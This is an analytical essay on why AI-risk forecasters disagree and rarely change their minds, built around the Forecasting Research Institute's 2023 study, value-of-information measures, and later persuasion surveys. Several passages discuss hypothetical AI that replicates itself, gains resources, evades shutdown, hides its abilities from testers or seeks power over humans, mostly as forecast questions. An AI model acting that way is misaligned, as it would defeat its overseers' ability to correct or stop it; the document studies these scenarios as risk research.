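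Dismissing the forecasters' stated reasons altogether would go too far. In *"I must have been confused." Thinking about thinking in refugee status decision-making*, Hynie, O'Hagan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 papers containing 108 studies of how well people understand their own thinking. They found that people are rarely completely unaware of how they make decisions, but their understanding can be incomplete or wrong. The review was a response to officials who disbelieve asylum seekers when they can't give a good account of their own memory or choices. It surveyed the range of findings without grading the quality of each study, so it doesn't show how often such accounts are wrong. It does give a reason not to assume that someone who explains their thinking poorly is being dishonest.

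Some details in FRI's record also suggest that participants understood their own changes fairly well. The participant who went from 21% to 18% remembered that regulation had barely featured in their original forecast, which is the opposite of the usual memory error. Others gave unflattering reasons, such as a typo or a number they had never properly thought through. Some skeptics openly credited discussion, which would be surprising if people generally failed to notice its influence.

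Data published by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) may allow a partial test. FRI recorded each participant's forecast of catastrophe alongside their answer to each shorter-range question, and it set a new batch of quick questions every two weeks. If the participant who started at 60% had already fallen to 30% by the middle of May, the public statement of May 30 can't have caused that drop, even if it seemed important in hindsight. In general, though, the data can't separate the effects of news and discussion, because participants were following the news and talking to opponents in the same weeks.

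### Changing one's mind without conceding

Forecasters may also find it more comfortable to credit an event than an opponent. If they say they changed their forecast because governments have started to act, they can maintain that the old one was right when they made it, whereas saying that an opponent's argument persuaded them means admitting they had overlooked or misjudged something.

People who have spent years warning about AI may find it flattering to think that the risk has fallen because leaders finally took it seriously, since that would mean their warnings were justified and worked. David Mathers, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, thought that AI safety researchers had a particular reason for bias, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. He added that superforecasters would lose little by deciding that the risk was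 2% or 3% rather than one in a thousand. The institute also raises the possibility that factors unrelated to evidence influence people's views on AI. It cites research on motivated cognition, in which people's wishes shape their reasoning, and suggests studying social and personality factors.

If Mathers is right, we would expect the pattern FRI found, in which skeptics admitted that a discussion changed their minds and concerned participants preferred to credit events in the world. But there is little direct evidence that pride influenced anyone's explanation. The concerned participant who began at 65% credited the forum without apparent difficulty. Skeptics who raised their forecasts could easily have saved face by citing GPT-4, which had just shown how fast AI was improving, yet most of them gave other reasons. Admitting an error may also earn a forecaster respect, since serious forecasters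 tend to admire a willingness to change one's mind.

An experimenter could test this by telling a random half of the participants that their opponents will read their reasons, and the other half that only the researchers will. If pride matters, the first group should credit events for their changed forecasts more often than the second, but both groups' forecasts should change by about the same amount.

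### When discussion changes the meaning of the news

News and argument may also have combined to change forecasts. FRI found the most written disagreement about AI risk in four areas, one of which was whether society would respond adequately. The skeptics had been arguing that it would. James, for example, compared humanity to an immune system that would react to harmful AI. Riley, from the concerned group, replied that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems and that the world had responded poorly to climate change. FRI's moderators sometimes joined in, and one told Zoe, another concerned participant, that regulators had slowed down self-driving cars and would probably clamp down on AI after any "warning shots".

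When the final survey asked for the skeptics' best arguments, Ume, a participant in the concerned group, wrote that dangers "will be apparent before they reach critical levels and can be addressed then". So at least one member of that group had this argument in mind in the spring when the public and governments began to react.

A conversation can make the news persuasive even if neither would have had an effect alone. Suppose a participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a strong public reaction is equally likely whether or not catastrophe follows. News of such a reaction shouldn't change their forecast. Now suppose a skeptic has convinced them that a strong reaction is twice as likely in futures without a catastrophe. This needn't change their forecast until they learn whether a strong reaction has occurred. If it has, their odds of catastrophe should halve, and their forecast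 should fall from 25% to about 14%. They would naturally, and correctly, say that the news had changed their mind, but it would have had no effect without the conversation.

The participant who went from 21% to 18% fits this explanation best, because they attributed the change to thinking more about regulation and what measures society would adopt. An opponent may have prompted that thinking, but FRI had also asked every participant to spend about an hour forecasting regulation, which could have been enough.

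There is some experimental evidence that reflection can change beliefs. *Thinking about Believing* (2024) describes a study in which people read a passage presenting evidence against their views and moved toward that evidence after researchers asked them to reflect on it. Some considered how the passage was written, while others compared it with their own beliefs. The second group seemed to move more, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that thinking harder adds much to reading attentively.

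The main evidence against a joint effect is that none of the three participants credited a skeptic with helping them interpret the news. In the final survey, no concerned participant named policy as their biggest disagreement with the skeptics, though one might expect some to have done so if policy had been central to what they learned. Some skeptics did name society's response. Blake, for example, thought humans had "a far stronger collective sense of self preservation" than the concerned group believed.

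To detect a joint effect of discussion and news, researchers would have to show the same news both to people who had talked to an opponent and to people who hadn't. If discussion changes how people interpret the news, those who had talked to an opponent should respond to it more strongly.

### Noise and other people's numbers

Some of the changes may have been just regression toward the mean. A participant whose forecast had drifted downward would still have to write something when asked for a reason, and could find one in the news.

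The two concerned participants who started highest lowered their forecasts by a combined 40 points, out of 55 for the whole group, which is consistent with this kind of drift. But drift should also have raised some of the low forecasts. The concerned participants who started at 10% and 9% didn't change their forecasts, and the one who started at 4% went lower. All six changes in the group were downward, so random variation is unlikely to explain the whole decrease.

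This explanation fits the skeptics better. Their two highest forecasts fell and their two lowest rose, even if we leave out the typo. The skeptic who moved a hundredfold described "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes". Researchers could measure how much each participant's forecasts vary by collecting two or three of them a few days apart before any discussion.

Participants might also have followed other people's forecasts, whatever arguments came with them. One skeptic admitted doubling a forecast because most people's were higher, adding "Wisdom of the crowds". Since that person's final forecast was 0.02%, they must have dropped to about 0.01% before the doubling, which means they moved far from the crowd and then slightly back toward it.

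No concerned participant said anything similar. The one who fell from 60% to 30% may have been deferring to colleagues, since two others in the group forecast 30% throughout. Deference to their own group can't explain why the participants who started at 22.9%, 21% and 4% moved further below its median. They might have been deferring to the skeptics, but Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that neither side trusted the other's reasoning enough to give its opinions much weight. Hiding everyone's forecasts from a random half of the participants would show how much seeing those numbers, apart from the arguments, affects people's forecasts.

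### A study that could separate the explanations

FRI couldn't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group. A better study would recruit skeptics and concerned forecasters and randomly assign people from each side to four groups, so that news and discussion varied independently.

| | Regular news briefing | No briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with an opponent | News and discussion | Discussion only |
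| The same hours spent forecasting alone | News only | Neither |

Nobody can keep people interested in AI away from the news for two months, so the briefings would have to cover real developments that most participants would otherwise miss, such as a draft regulation or a change in one company's safety rules.

If events change forecasts by themselves, both groups that get briefings should move by similar amounts. If opponents' arguments change forecasts, both groups that have calls should move. If the calls change how people interpret the news, the group that gets both briefings and calls should move by more than the separate effects of the two added together. If all four groups move equally, the likely causes are the forecasting exercises, news that everyone saw anyway, or the drift that repeated early forecasts would help to measure.

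Participants would explain each change when they made it, so that they were less likely to misremember their reasons. Two outsiders who didn't know which group or side a person belonged to would then sort the reasons into types, such as events, arguments, the person's own calculations and other people's forecasts. The reason given by the participant who went from 21% to 18% shows why two people are needed, because one could reasonably classify it as an event and the other as further thought.

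The researchers could then compare the reasons participants gave with the actual causes. Suppose the discussion-only group's forecasts fell five points more than those of the group with neither news nor discussion, but both groups credited public events equally often. Discussion would have caused the extra fall without the participants noticing or admitting it. If the discussion-only group also credited events less often when only the researchers could read their reasons, pride would be part of the explanation.

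Such a study would have to be much larger than FRI's. The concerned participants' changes ranged from 0 to 30 points. If future changes varied as much, each group would need about 50 concerned forecasters to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. Measured in log-odds, which reduces the influence of the fall from 60% to 30%, about 30 per group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the concerned group's average change in 2023. Detecting an equally large joint effect of news and discussion would take about twice as many people per group.

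## The evidence each side said would change its mind (2023–2024)

Eight weeks of argument changed the 2023 groups' forecasts only a little. FRI also asked the groups to look for cruxes that would change their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks FRI picked about eleven of the most promising, ending up with 33 questions for participants to answer in ten minutes each. It turned the best ideas into four additional, more detailed questions that took about an hour each. All but one of the 37 questions would resolve by 2030.

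For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and their forecast of catastrophe if it was. FRI then calculated what their forecast would be if the answer was no. For example, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of catastrophe and thinks yes and no are equally likely might raise their forecast to 15% after a yes. Their forecast after a no must then be 5%, so that the two average 10%.

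### Measuring how much a question matters

A question may be a poor crux because the answer is nearly certain, or because neither answer would change anyone's mind. FRI's measure, value of information (VOI), takes account of both. It starts with the size of the change from a current forecast p to a new forecast q, using a formula called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

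The divergence between a forecaster's original forecast, p, and updated forecast, q, is the average improvement in logarithmic score from using q instead of p, if q is right. It is zero if the forecast stays the same. A question's value of information (VOI) is the average of the divergences after a yes and after a no, weighted by the probability of each answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happened, she would raise her forecast to 28%.

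| Answer | Chance | Alice's new forecast | KL divergence from 20% | Chance × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 28% | 0.0080 | 0.0028 |
| No | 65% | 15.7% | 0.0027 | 0.0017 |

The VOI is the sum of the last column, 0.0045. The most informative question possible would tell Alice for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, and its VOI would be 0.217. Her question has a VOI of about 2.1% of that. Percentages of the maximum make it easier to compare the two groups, because a skeptic at 0.1% has little uncertainty to remove. The maximum is 0.0034 for that skeptic and 0.24 for someone at 25%.

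Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much learning the answer to a question is expected to shrink the disagreement between two people, Alice and Bob. Rosenberg and colleagues define that disagreement as the sum of two KL divergences. One measures what Alice would gain by adopting Bob's forecast if he is right, and the other measures what Bob would gain by adopting hers if she is right. The sum equals the gap between their probabilities (as a decimal) multiplied by the gap between their log-odds (in base 10). Two people therefore count as far apart only if they differ noticeably in both probability and log-odds.

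In one example, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming and puts the risk of doom at 60%. Bob puts both at 1%. If AGI arrives, both would put the risk at 60%. If it doesn't, Alice would stay at 60% and Bob would drop to 0.4%.

| | Alice | Bob | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 1% | 1.28 |
| If AGI arrives | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| If it doesn't | 60% | 0.4% | 1.53 |

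FRI weights the two outcomes by the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Alice's odds of AGI are 99 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so the mean is even odds. The expected disagreement is therefore half of 1.53, or 0.765, and the VOD is the reduction from 1.28, about 0.52. A negative VOD would mean that learning the answer is expected to increase their disagreement. The question is useless to Alice alone, since she would say 60% either way, but very useful to the pair.

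The example works because Alice and Bob disagree strongly about whether AGI will arrive. If two people agree on how likely a crux is, its VOD can never be above zero. Each person's forecast after learning the answer must, on average, equal their current forecast, so the gap between two people who give the answers the same probabilities can't be expected to shrink. A good shared crux therefore has an answer that will surprise one person more than the other.

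### The best shared crux

The question that did best by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could effectively plan how to replicate themselves, gain resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The median skeptic gave such a conclusion a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

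The eleven people on each side formed 121 possible pairs of opponents. This was the best convergent question for 49 of those pairs, counting both the ten-minute and the hour-long version. The runner-up, about AI that writes and releases better AI software without permission, was best for seven.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking, a skeptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

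| | Blake | Yael | Percentage-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast after the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if there is no such finding | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

FRI reports that the expected gap falls from 22.7 points to 21.48, a reduction of 5.35%. That percentage is correct for the KL measure, but the 21.48 seems to come from applying it to the 22.7 points. The gap would be 30.3 points with the finding and 19.2 without it, and weighting these by the pair's combined 22% chance of the finding gives 21.7. The log-odds gap would shrink by less than 2%. On any of these measures, nearly all of the disagreement would remain after resolving the best question FRI found.

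A positive finding would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected narrowing comes from the likelier case, in which there is no such finding by 2030 and Yael becomes slightly less worried. It also depends on whose probability of a positive finding is right. At Blake's 15%, the average gap would fall to about 20.9 points, but at Yael's 31.5% it would stay at 22.7.

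Learning the answer would reduce disagreement more for other pairs. Flint, a skeptic, gave the finding a 1% chance and Riley, from the concerned group, gave it 55%, so one of them was likely to be very surprised. The answer would remove about 23% of their disagreement on the KL measure.

Some skeptics said a positive finding would raise their forecasts sharply. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, because a self-replicating "AGI virus" would need only one mistake or one malicious person to release it. Gus would go from 0.5% to 5%. The skeptics' median after a positive finding is 1% in the main results, ten times their usual forecast, but only 0.25% in an appendix. James was less impressed, since a model might barely have the three abilities and the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

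The concerned participants disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Five would raise their forecasts by 5 to 20 points, but Ume would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a model capable of all this would show it to its testers only if it was on their side, or hostile and foolish enough to reveal itself. Others thought a positive result would at least mean that people were testing AI properly.

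Some people also doubted the test. Zoe thought evading shutdown would be much harder than the other two abilities, because copies running on rented servers leave records people can trace. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement similarly complained that one criterion was far harder than the rest for models that need specialized hardware.

### Each side would follow its own people

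The next table shows how informative each group's leading questions were to its median member, as a percentage of the maximum VOI.

| What would happen by 2030 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| METR or a similar group reports the three dangerous abilities | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
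| Three of five named alignment researchers say their forecast of AI catastrophe has halved | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0% | 2.04% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% |

Each group's best question was whether people it already agreed with would change their minds. If three of the five researchers, who included Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, halved their forecasts, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question said they would not change their forecasts at all. Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and that any change would depend on why they had changed their minds.

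This could be simple conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants took a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence. That would be a reasonable inference. But because the two sides trust different people, news of the same change of mind would influence one side and have almost no effect on the other.

The question about researchers' views was the most divisive of those resolving by 2030. In the middle pair, Riley put the risk at 30% and Claire, a skeptic, put it at one in a billion. Riley would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they didn't, while Claire's forecast wouldn't change. Riley gave the reassuring outcome a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%. Their combined odds make that outcome unlikely, so the expected gap between them grows from 30 points to about 33. The METR question should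 narrow the gap between Yael and Blake because it concerns an alarming event that Yael thought was likelier than Blake did. If the event doesn't happen, the more worried person becomes less worried.

Rosenberg and colleagues say that the two groups' top cruxes had nothing else in common, which is true of each side's five highest questions by raw VOI. But when VOI is measured as a percentage of the maximum, the METR question ranks second for the skeptics, so the groups' cruxes overlapped more than the raw ranking suggests.

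The skeptics' low scores also partly reflect their confidence that alarming events wouldn't happen. FRI recalculated VOI using the concerned group's probability for each event, but kept the skeptics' own estimates of how much each event would change their forecasts. The METR question rose from eighth place to second, and its median VOI became about 120 times as large. If the concerned group's probabilities were right, the skeptics had far more to learn by 2030 than they expected.

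### Growth, milestones and hasty answers

Six questions had no value to the median member of either group. One was whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, and some noted that such fast growth would not be unprecedented. The others included whether AI by itself would write several academic review articles and best-selling phone apps, whether the US government would require testing before companies deployed AI, and whether concern about AI would divide along party lines.

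Two other milestones would not change the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe. One was AI reliably writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030, which both groups thought likely. The other was AI solving one of several famous mathematical problems, to which the skeptics gave a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. Eve, a skeptic in the data that the Forecasting Research Institute published, is a typical example of someone whose forecast would not move. She saw a 15% chance that AI would play a large part in the worst cyberattacks, but she put the chance of catastrophe at 3% whether it did or not.

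A question could score zero even when its topic was relevant. Both sides thought it important whether AI systems would tend to seek power and avoid shutdown, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of such behavior scored zero. Ume thought the demonstrations would be too easy to produce, and Wesley said that everything depended on who judged them.

Economic growth mattered much more over a longer period. The only question that didn't resolve by 2030 was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The median forecast was 43% among the concerned and 2% among the skeptics, and every concerned forecaster gave a higher probability than any skeptic did. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum.

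The forecasters disagreed, though, about what such growth would mean for human survival. Across both groups, ten people said it would make them more worried, eight said less worried, and four said neither. Vincent would put the risk at 60%, because AI powerful enough to transform the economy would probably be powerful enough to destroy it. Stella would put it at 1%. The question counted only output under human control, and she thought people who could control such systems would already have solved much of the problem.

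Some of these answers were inconsistent. FRI asked twice, in the same words, about AI causing two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe if these disasters happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% after an hour, which was lower than its forecast if they didn't happen. Individual answers after an hour's thought ranged from 6% to 90%. The skeptics gave a 15% chance that the US would adopt at least four of Luke Muehlhauser's twelve AI policies, then about a 50% chance that it would adopt at least five.

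The groups were also small. When FRI repeatedly drew new samples from its participants, the concerned group's two best questions nearly always stayed near the top. Among skeptics, the question about superforecasters changing their minds outranked each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples, but the order of many of those others was mostly noise.

Answers also depended on how people imagined each event. Alex Lawsen suggested that someone who expects dangerous AI might picture a system resisting a powerful government, while a skeptic might picture one that only technically meets the criteria. They could then seem to disagree about what the event would mean, even if they would react the same way to the same version of it.

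Most participants seem to have considered everything they would learn about the world from an event, not just its direct effects. For example, new AI laws might make people safer but also be a sign that something frightening had led politicians to pass them. A participant whose forecast of existential risk would rise after such laws passed might still support them.

### Why skeptics could expect only small changes

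A skeptic's current forecast limits the chance they can consistently give to a large increase later. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to their forecast ever reaching 1%, because a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. Even then, their forecast would have to fall to zero in every other case. They can give at most a 0.5% chance to reaching 20%, the concerned group's final median. A skeptic who thinks a large increase is more likely than these limits allow should raise their forecast now.

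FRI checked for this kind of inconsistency and asked people to revise impossible answers. It then dropped 13 of 647 sets of forecasts, six because they were still impossible and seven because they implied a risk of 0% or 100% if the question resolved "no". Four of the 13 came from the question about superforecasters changing their minds. The mistake is easy to make there, since a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and would move to 5% if superforecasters did can't consistently give more than a 2% chance that superforecasters will.

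The same arithmetic limits the concerned group much less. Someone who puts the risk at 25% could consistently see a 75% chance of falling to 1%, as long as they would otherwise rise to 97%. The group's modest expected changes therefore need another explanation. Events by 2030 may reveal little about the risk by 2100, or FRI may not have found the best questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also suggests that no single question is likely to remove much of a large disagreement, because people would already disagree less if it could. This doesn't have to be true, since Alice and Bob are 59 points apart and one question would remove about 40% of their disagreement on average. FRI's claim would be true if people agreed on the odds of each crux, but they disagreed widely about the odds on some of the questions FRI asked.

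Several cruxes together might reduce disagreement more than any one of them. If each of ten cruxes removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, together they would remove about 40%. But nobody asked participants how they would react to combinations of events, and the cruxes overlap. For example, if METR finds evidence of power-seeking, AI can probably also improve its own software.

Individuals' best questions were also more informative than their groups' best questions. For at least half of the concerned participants, the most informative question scored at least 5% of the maximum, and for at least half of the skeptics, it scored at least 9.5%. For a concerned participant whose forecast is 25%, a score of 5% is roughly equivalent to a one-in-five chance of dropping to about 6% and a four-in-five chance of rising to about 30%. Many people could therefore name something that would change their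 minds substantially, but they named different things.

### Disagreement about when

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also surveyed everyone about the more distant future. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

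The skeptics thought AI could be better than people at most mental work for centuries without taking over. A "long tail" of important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Machines might remain clumsy in the physical world, where much of the power lies. People might also choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The skeptics gave that last possibility a 20.4% chance by 2100, while the concerned group gave it 4%.

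The survey also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction (by accident or through human or machine intent), cuts the human population by more than half, or leaves people in the median country rating their lives below 4 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
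| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

(The skeptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median.)

Over a thousand years, the groups' forecasts were close. Skeptics gave a 30% chance of a bad outcome, and the concerned group gave 40%. The log-odds gap between the groups' end-of-study forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 5.34. It was 1.88 for the broader set of bad outcomes by 2100 and only 0.44 for that set over a thousand years. In percentage points, however, the gap by 2100 was larger for the broader set (27.4) than for existential catastrophe (19.9).

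Both groups appeared to consider AI dangerous and disagreed partly about how soon, but they may also have feared different outcomes. For this century, the concerned group gave a 12% chance to AI intentionally causing extinction, while the skeptics gave about 0.02%. The skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to people using AI to make life miserable, for instance through a surveillance state. The figures for later centuries combine all these outcomes, so they don't show whether the skeptics expected late extinction or a bad but survivable future.

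Timing doesn't fully explain the disagreement about risk this century, either. If both groups expected extremely capable AI by 2100, they must also have disagreed about what it would do. Concerned participants thought many goals would give an advanced AI a reason to take resources from humans or remove them as a threat. Skeptics accepted that this was possible but saw no reason to think such goals especially likely. Blake asked who would bother to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, and Dean argued that deceiving people takes effort that an AI could better use on its task.

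### How far to trust a long argument

Rosenberg and colleagues also suspected that the two groups disagreed about more than AI. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that people can learn much about the future from such arguments. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humanity would soon die out after hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

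If this is right, it helps explain some of the cruxes. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to 2% but leave the median skeptic's unchanged. Skeptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous before they worried much more.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned this account. One pointed out that it describes a general difference in outlook only if the concerned group reasons this way about other subjects. If they reason this way only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

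Another suggested that the difference came from the positions people were defending. No technology has ever been able to kill everyone, so a skeptic can point to the past. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain, in several steps, how it would happen. On this view, skeptics might argue the same way if they had to defend a prediction of something unprecedented.

David Mathers thought this was probably the right explanation, but said it didn't help the concerned side. Forecasters get no credit for defending a difficult position well, and long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong. That is a good reason for caution, but an argument's length depends partly on how someone tells it. Mathers was most moved by a very short one, that creating agents more powerful than us could end with them in charge. Wesley, from the concerned group, also thought the basic case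 was simple, since people are trying to build something that could kill everyone and don't know how to control what it would want.

FRI proposed studying whether the same people differ in this way in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts. Without such evidence, attributing the remaining disagreement to "worldview" does little to explain it.

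In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in public arguments. They used several language models to break down what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026, and to sort the premises behind each conclusion, including unstated ones, into types. They then compared optimists with pessimists on existential risk across 9,182 pairs of opposed arguments, looking for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled some other point.

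| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest of the disagreement is about definitions. The speakers mostly agreed about present facts but were mainly divided over whether AI is something its designers can shape and control or something whose abilities emerge in ways they can't foresee. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about whether progress will be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

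Koçak and colleagues note that FRI's collaboration also pointed to disagreement about causes and forecasts more than about moral values. Even if METR reported dangerous abilities, the median skeptic would put the risk at 1% or less and the median concerned participant at 25% or more. This also fits with a disagreement about causes, because learning that the abilities exist wouldn't settle much of the disagreement about what they would lead to.

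The podcast analysis covers only public statements, and it can miss the difference in outlook that FRI suspected. It looks for claims that contradict each other, but two people can accept the same claims with different confidence. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has five premises, the typical number in the podcast arguments. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a 59% chance. At 60% each, a person would still think every premise more likely than not, but the combined chance would be 8%.

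## Newcomers, audiences and specialists: who moves after hearing the arguments (2022–2026)

FRI's forecasters barely changed their estimates after months of argument, but they were an unusual group, and many had already settled on a view of AI. Other researchers have put similar arguments to a lecture audience, members of the public and AI specialists, many of whom knew little about the arguments beforehand.

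### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes asking Soares to explain his case further and raising objections he had collected beforehand. One objection was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

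Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports attendees' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies went ahead "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

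| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Same range | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining attendee had heard nothing about the subject before, and also moved up.)

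Nine people with a little familiarity changed their answers, and all nine went up, by about one range on average. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, all nine would go up only once in 512 times, so random drift is a poor explanation. But without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from a wish to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The attendees had also chosen to come to an event with an alarming title, and more than half put the risk at 40% or higher before it began.

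The link with familiarity is less certain than the table suggests, because Kestin and Soares didn't ask people how much they had already known until the second survey, after the talk. People who found the talk surprising might have concluded that they had known very little, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, too few to show that experts in general became less worried.

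Most of the audience stayed in the same range, so staying put isn't unique to experienced forecasters. Some may still have changed their minds, since a move from 41% to 59% falls within one range and wouldn't show up in the survey.

The event may also have created a disagreement between people who knew more about the subject and people who knew less. Their estimates didn't clearly differ beforehand, but afterwards those who had known less gave higher ones. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. The wording of the question may have helped to keep estimates high, because people had to set aside regulation and other outside intervention. That left little room for the argument, made by skeptics in FRI's 2023 study, that society would respond to danger.

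### Single arguments, with and without replies

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a much simpler test that AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, ran on about 570 members of the American public. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, then read one short argument, rated it and gave a new estimate. The average first estimate was 24% and the median was 11%.

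In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. For example, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that AI will intensify competition, which can lead to results nobody wants. The counterargument is that it isn't clear how AI would affect the world's many competitive situations. AI Impacts reports changes for 40 people who were given arguments with counterarguments. Of these, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. People often lowered their estimates even though they said they found the argument for AI risk fairly compelling.

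The main round, with 500 people, left out the counterarguments. Of these, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%, apparently meaning percentage points. If about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about 7% of the time. The argument without counterarguments therefore had little effect, and possibly none.

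The drop in the first round is less likely to be chance, since a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur only about 1% of the time if both directions were equally likely. But AI Impacts compared different rounds of what it calls a "small and scrappy" poll and did not randomize who saw the replies. A commenter suggested adding an answer to each counterargument, which might reverse the direction again or, ideally, leave only the effect of the arguments themselves.

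The answer format also affected the results. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and others pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their estimates more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice. Button users gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Nathan Young, one of the two researchers, thought buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. The average change was only 1.3 points, so the answer format could matter more than which argument people read.

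Ratings of how compelling an argument is are a poor guide to whether it will change anyone's forecast. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which consisted only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from the top for how compelling people found it but third from the bottom for raising estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

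The argument that did worst at raising estimates was an appeal to expert opinion. It mentioned 5% as an example of the chance experts give to extinction, and a commenter guessed that people who had started higher moved down toward that number. If so, expert opinion did influence them, but not in the direction the argument intended.

### AI researchers who were new to the subject

Many people who build AI systems have hardly encountered the case for AI risk, so even an outsider might teach them something about it. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates argued mainly that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that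 they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

*Quantitative analysis of interviews* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 24 of the 58 researchers who answered the question said they had changed their mind about something during the interview. The true share was probably lower, since Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds. Gates emailed 86 of the researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work.

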